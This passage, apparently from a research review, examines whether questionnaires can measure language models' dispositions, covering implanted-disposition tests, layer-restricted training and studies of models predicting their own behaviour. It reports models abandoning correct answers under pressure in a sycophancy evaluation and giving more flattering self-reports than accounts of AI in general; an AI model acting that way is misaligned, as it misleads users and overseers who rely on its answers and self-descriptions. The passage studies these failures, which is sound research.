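A clear change in concessions that doesn't show up in the scores would count against the questionnaire. If the testers got 10 of the 20 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from 27% to 73%. That would exclude the 80% accuracy the researcher had hoped for, but not a weaker ability to tell the copies apart. If the concessions hadn't changed either, the researcher would have to start the test again with better training.

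Researchers could train another set of copies to describe themselves warmly, without teaching them anything about negotiation. If their agreeableness scores rose as much as those of the copies that learned to concede, a high score in a model whose training is unknown could come from either kind of training. The score would then be hard to interpret for commercial models, whose developers may well have used both. This wouldn't make the questionnaire invalid by the causal definition, since people can also learn to give better answers in a job application.

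### From an implanted disposition to an ordinary model

A questionnaire could pass this test and still fail on unaltered models. An implanted disposition is usually strong, narrow and recent. An ordinary model's tendency to give way may result from many kinds of training combined, none of which left anything the model can report.

How a preference is trained into a model can determine whether the model reports it accurately. Atkinson and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same choices but varied which of its 40 layers the training could change. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model reported its preferences much more accurately than when training could change later layers as well. The researchers suggest that a preference has to sit early enough in the network for the parts that put it into words to use it. If so, ordinary training may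 not put dispositions early enough for a model to report them accurately.

Evidence from unaltered models is much less favourable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately) to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of several school and university subjects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of .04 with what they did. The correlation rose to .24 when they saw the exact test questions.

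Even that modest success did not come from self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour just as well (.28). The average of other models' self-reports predicted it better (.35). Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Self-reports from the leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no more accurate than those from smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

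These predictions concerned how one model's behaviour varies between situations, so they don't directly test whether a questionnaire can rank different models. Contreras tested that with 25 unaltered models, whose self-reports mostly failed to match people's ratings.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour better may not solve the problem. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict properties of their own answers, and that their predictions adapt when their behaviour changes. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models' predictions improved for the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had acted before the training.

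An implant experiment also can't show that scores are comparable between models, because it compares two copies of one model, and both share whatever baseline the developer's training produced. A questionnaire could pass the blind test in each of two models that give way equally often and still give them different scores.
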